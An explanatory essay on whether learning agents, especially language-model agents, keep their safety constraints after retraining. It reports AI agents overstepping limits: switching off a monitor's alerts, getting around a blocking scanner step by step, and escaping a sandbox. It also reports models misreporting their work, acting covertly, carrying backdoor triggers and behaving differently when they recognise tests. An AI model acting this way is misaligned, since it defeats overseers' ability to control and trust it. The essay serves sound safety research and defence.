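These shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second about 0.8 per cent, and the thousandth about one in 20 million. The thousandth test then needs about 21,000 trials. With probability at least 95 per cent, no test will pass a policy that exceeds the limit.

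Each test needs new data, however, because an agent that fails, changes its policy and retakes the test on the same data gradually learns to pass that particular test. A thousand tests would need about 18.5 million trials in all. A failed test also uses up its share of the budget, because the test could have passed an unsafe policy. Proposing many poor candidates therefore makes it harder for the agent to get a good one accepted later.

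Wang and colleagues give a single bound for a whole family of rules, so they don't need new data each time. But people must choose a limited family beforehand, and the bound is looser for a more flexible family. Berkenkamp and colleagues have a similar trade-off, since one value of δ covers all their updates but the margins of error in their theory include a term that grows with the number of measurements.

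### When the world no longer fits the data

The budget covers only the risk that the data are unrepresentative by chance. It doesn't cover distribution shift, where the agent meets conditions different from those in which the data were collected.

Suppose a delivery robot bumps into something on 2 per cent of trips on dry days and 12 per cent on icy days. If one trip in ten is icy, the average collision rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.03, and with 8,000 trips the robot passes the test for a limit of 0.05. In a hard winter with ice on four trips in ten, the rate rises to 0.06. The robot now exceeds the limit, even though its policy is the same and there was no statistical error in the test.

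The test's upper limit of 0.044 left a margin of about 0.006 below the permitted 0.05. Costs are at most 1, so the result would still hold after any change that affected no more than about 0.6 per cent of trips. The hard winter changed 30 per cent of them. Designers can require a wider margin, but to choose its size they have to guess how much the world will change.

Learning also causes shifts, because a new policy takes the agent into new situations. Constrained Policy Optimization accounts for this with a term in its bound, the one that came to 140. Importance sampling can correct for the change of policy, but not for a change in the patient's metabolism. Berkenkamp's agent enters only states where its model is accurate enough, but the proof assumes that the machine does not change while the agent is learning about it. All these methods would need new assumptions or new data if a part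 wore out.

Robots that rely on neural networks are particularly vulnerable to changes in their environment because, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, neural network policies are well known to generalise poorly to conditions outside their training data. An agent can collect new data after its environment changes, but until it has enough, it has to act on a policy whose test result may no longer apply.

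Detecting the change also takes time. If the robot's average has risen to 0.06, it takes about 15,000 trips to show with 95 per cent confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality, that the average is above 0.05. By then the robot will have had about 900 collisions. A sharper test would detect the change sooner, though not immediately.

Testing separately for each condition can reveal the danger in advance. The original 8,000 trips include about 800 icy ones, enough to show that the robot exceeds the limit on ice, so the designers could keep it indoors on icy days. But this works only for conditions that occurred often enough in the data and that somebody thought to record.

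## What can be shown about agents built on language models?

A language model is a large neural network that continues text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model receives a task in ordinary language and responds with tool calls, which are requests to read a file, run a command or send a message. A program carries out each call and adds the result to the model's input.

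Gordon could prove properties of her rovers because their constraints were formulas, their actions fitted in a table and every learning step was one of a dozen operators. None of this is true of an agent built on a language model. Almost all the evidence on whether such an agent still follows its rules after more training comes from tests, and the few proofs that exist are about the programs around the model.

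### Why the earlier proofs do not carry over

Developers want an agent to stay within the scope of its task, but nobody has a formula for this, so they put the rule in words and train the model to follow it. The model then has to interpret the words. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a chat service. The agent switched off a safety monitor's alerts because it took the instruction to cover them, which is one possible reading.

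The set of possible actions is also open-ended. Gordon's lander can transmit, pause or receive, whereas many language-model agents can run any command they write, so one tool call may contain a whole program. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide for every such program whether it deletes a file. Harmless calls can also add up to a harmful result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that got around a scanner that had blocked it, using steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

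Agents built on language models usually learn through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Either can change every weight. Network verifiers, which already struggle with small policies, cannot establish how such a change affects a model with billions of weights. A language model also gives every possible next piece of text some probability, as softmax policies do with actions, so testers can only measure how often it breaks a rule.

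An agent's behaviour can change during a run even if its weights do not. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. Testing an agent for the first hour of its work is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in the tenth hour.

### Fine-tuning can undo rules it never mentions

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that further training can easily remove this constraint. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed to undo its refusals, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. This second result matters more for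 a learning agent because it shows that training can weaken a constraint without anyone intending it.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a computer security class.

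Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Gordon's incremental search began at the changed transition. A checker has no such starting point in these experiments, because the training data were about code and the violations occurred in conversations about other subjects.

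How often this happens is less clear. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two. The problem was concentrated in families of models with more than 200 billion parameters (weights), far more than the Llama model's 70 billion. These figures are hard to compare because, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

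*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and suggests that some of the effect may come from superficial features of the data. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

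This is a fair criticism of claims that emergent misalignment reveals something deep and stable in a model, but it does not help anyone who wants a guarantee. If the length of the examples can determine whether an update breaks a rule, designers cannot tell from a description of the update whether it is safe.

### Can developers prevent the damage?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* offers the simplest remedy, which is to stop training early. The models learned the task they were trained for before they became misaligned, so this avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment.

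In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss (the error on the training data). The two results are compatible, because a run that stops early gives up some performance. But a developer who wants the last few per cent of performance may have to accept worse alignment.

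Zhang and colleagues also found that they could use a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. If this result holds up, testers could concentrate on the questions most at risk of misaligned answers. This would be a statistical analogue of Gordon's incremental check, but it would not be sound, because a question predicted to get a well-aligned answer might still get a misaligned one.

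*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the strongest preventive result. It starts from one of several competing explanations, that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" the model already contains. A small set of directions in the activations seemed to carry this persona, and removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero. Adding the same directions to an unmodified model made it misaligned.

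Removing the persona resembles using boxes of weights to keep a small network within a proved range, since both restrict what training can do. But the box comes with a proof about every network inside it, while the evidence for removing the persona is an evaluation that found no violations in 83 clusters of answers. Even if these clusters were independent random samples of everything people might ask, this result would give 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3.5 per cent of such clusters contain a violation. The effect also depends on what is restricted, because applying the same restriction to the weight updates instead of the activations changed nothing.

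### Training on written rules

More training can also strengthen a constraint. In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, developers give a model written rules and train it to reason about the relevant ones before it acts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of this method. The rules in the study prohibited covert actions, such as lying about what the model had done or secretly doing a task badly.

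In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini. This is a large improvement, but the models still sometimes acted covertly. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that met 1,000 independent situations of this kind would have a 98 per cent chance of acting covertly at least once. Ordinary tasks should present such situations less often than these tests did.

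The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six OpenAI models studied did worse in a safety test than in comparable decisions in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real decisions came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One might instead have expected every model to behave better when it recognised a test.

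The likely reason is that the models misjudged the purpose of the test. The model succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where it correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, but in only 22.8 per cent of those where it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions, which supports this explanation. The tests matched real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

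Both studies undermine the use of confidence bounds on these agents. If an agent behaves differently because it recognises a trial, three million trials without a violation bound only the rate of violations in trials, and running more trials doesn't bound the rate outside them.

Retraining makes language models harder to test. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models detects tests more easily, so an environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Testers may therefore have to build a new check for each retrained model, whereas Gordon's agents could rerun the same check after every change.

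### Rules that a program enforces on tool calls

A program that sits between the model and its tools can enforce some rules whatever the model has learned. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a small language for writing such rules. A rule consists of an event that triggers it, conditions to test and a response. For example, whenever the agent is about to run a command, the program tests whether the command would delete files outside a certain folder. If it would, the program blocks the command and asks the user.

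Suppose p is a condition on tool calls that an ordinary program can compute. If the program examines every call and blocks those that satisfy p, then □¬p is true of the calls that get through. As with other safety filters, the proof survives any amount of retraining. It relies on three assumptions:

- every call passes through the program;
- the program computes p correctly;
- the agent cannot alter the program or the rules.

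The difficulty is choosing p, as it was with "Never delete a user's file". An operating system that gives the agent read-only access to a folder protects it better than a rule that blocks commands containing the word "delete", because the system checks the attempted change rather than the text of the command. With read-only access, the agent could still send the folder's contents to the wrong person.

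In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by programming agents and all the hazardous actions in tasks for simulated robots. Self-driving cars using it complied fully with the traffic laws that its rules covered. A correctly enforced rule prevents only the harms that somebody described, so the remaining unsafe executions by programming agents do not mean that AgentSpec sometimes failed to enforce a rule.

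AgentSpec can also leave some tasks to a language model, and proofs about the program do not cover how well the model does them. When a rule is triggered, AgentSpec can have the model examine its own action. Models can also write the rules. In the robot tasks, about 96 per cent of the actions flagged by rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote were risky, but these rules caught only 71 per cent of the risky actions. One can prove that the program will apply the rules without knowing which risky actions they miss.

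Rules about single calls also miss harm that builds up over several. One approach is to track where information comes from. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which deals with instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for an agent to find. Their system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a program of tool calls.
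2. Another model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as an address, but cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, records the origin of every value and checks a security policy before each call.

Untrusted text therefore cannot change which steps the program contains, and the policy can stop private data from going to an address taken from a stranger's email. The guarantee does not depend on either model's weights, but it doesn't cover mistakes, such as the second model extracting the wrong address from a trusted document, which may still happen. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks, the system completed 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, which seems a modest reduction.

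Developers use another model as a monitor to catch harmful sequences of actions that nobody can describe in advance. OpenAI built one that reviews everything an agent has done so far and can pause it. When the company replayed situations where an agent had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is useful evidence about known failures, but the monitor is itself a neural network, and nobody has proved that it will recognise a new kind of failure.

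The assumption that every call passes through the checker can also fail. An agent that runs its own code may reach the network directly, so developers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. In September 2026, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. A proof about the checker would have remained valid, but it would not have covered traffic that bypassed the checker.

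### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for extending proofs from tool calls to effects on the world. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

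This is S ⊨ P with an environment model, as in Gordon's work, but at a much larger scale. A language model can propose a plan or controller along with a proof, and a small, fixed checker can accept or reject the proposal, so nobody necessarily has to verify the language model's weights. Each new proposal needs its own proof, and a controller that keeps learning needs a new proof after every change.

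The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that for threats involving biology or human society, nobody has models or data precise enough to make a strong proof meaningful. The specification is a similar problem because "harm" is still as hard to define as it was in Asimov's law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its sketches of safety arguments that it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world.

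Supporters can answer that engineers already have good models of some systems, such as power grids, and that a guarantee would be valuable there. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to pursue this approach. The world model also need not be certain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) derives bounds on the probability of harm when several theories of the world remain plausible.

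Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 per cent and predicts a 0.1 per cent chance that an action will cause harm. A second theory has a probability of 10 per cent and predicts a 20 per cent chance. The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 2.1 per cent, so a filter that applied a 5 per cent limit to the average would allow the action. The method instead looks for a theory that is plausible and also predicts a high chance of harm. One version multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and picks the theory with the larger result. This is the second theory, which scores 0.02 against 0.0009 for the first. The filter then uses the second theory's estimate of 20 per cent and blocks the action.

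As the agent gathers data, false theories lose probability and the filter can become less cautious, as the adaptive filter did when it learned how well a train could brake. The result holds only if the true theory is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn the result into a practical safeguard, and searching all plausible theories of what an email might lead to is far harder than estimating one braking force.

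Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising as a way to extend shields and filters to larger engineered systems. For an agent that can use a computer and the internet, nobody has a world model good enough for the certificate to provide much assurance.

### Safety cases

Developers who cannot prove a system is safe can still make a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Rushby was proposing by 2009. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and that each case covers deployment in a given context. Proofs, tests and monitoring can all serve as evidence, and the argument has to show how they support the conclusion. Ideally, Anthropic would like that conclusion to be a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

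On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Under the guidelines, the company should have structured safety documentation both before such a training run starts and before it continues. A safety argument about an earlier version of a model is therefore not supposed to carry over automatically to the version produced by further training.

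The guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several measures. Under the guidelines, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which that recognition blocks further progress. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Urgent alerts should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

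People also have to look for weaknesses in the argument. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026), another team member writes a dissenting report, the training team must respond to it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected runs.

This is close to Gordon's cycle of verifying, learning and reverifying, with people in place of the model checker. Her checker could prove that a new plan satisfied a constraint, but the reviewers have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also don't cover deployment.

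Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an *attempted* violation as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts seems right for an agent that will be trained again, since the safeguard's success is no evidence of what the next version will try.

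### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

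Digital Trends reports that the newer model had improved in another respect, as it was less inclined to stop before finishing a task. It also reports that Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. An agent can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Training that rewards persistence may therefore weaken the constraint unless the training tasks also teach the agent to distinguish missing permissions from obstacles it should overcome, though OpenAI had not yet investigated what caused the regression.

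The decision worked like a failed Seldonian test, in which the algorithm returns no solution and the user keeps the old policy. The tests detected that a new version was worse at keeping to a constraint, and OpenAI acted on the result. It planned to train the same base model further, so the next candidate will need testing again. A violation proves that the model can break the rule, but a pass is weaker evidence, because the tests may have missed a problem or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

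OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that a stop command can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds. The command acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not have to build its own switch.

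Outside evaluators will examine some of this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Earlier joint work found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, another evaluator, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These evaluators can observe a model while it is still learning instead of only testing it after training.

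At the end of November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Reliable monitoring would let developers catch more violations, but stopping one in time would still depend on how fast the agent acts and what it can access.
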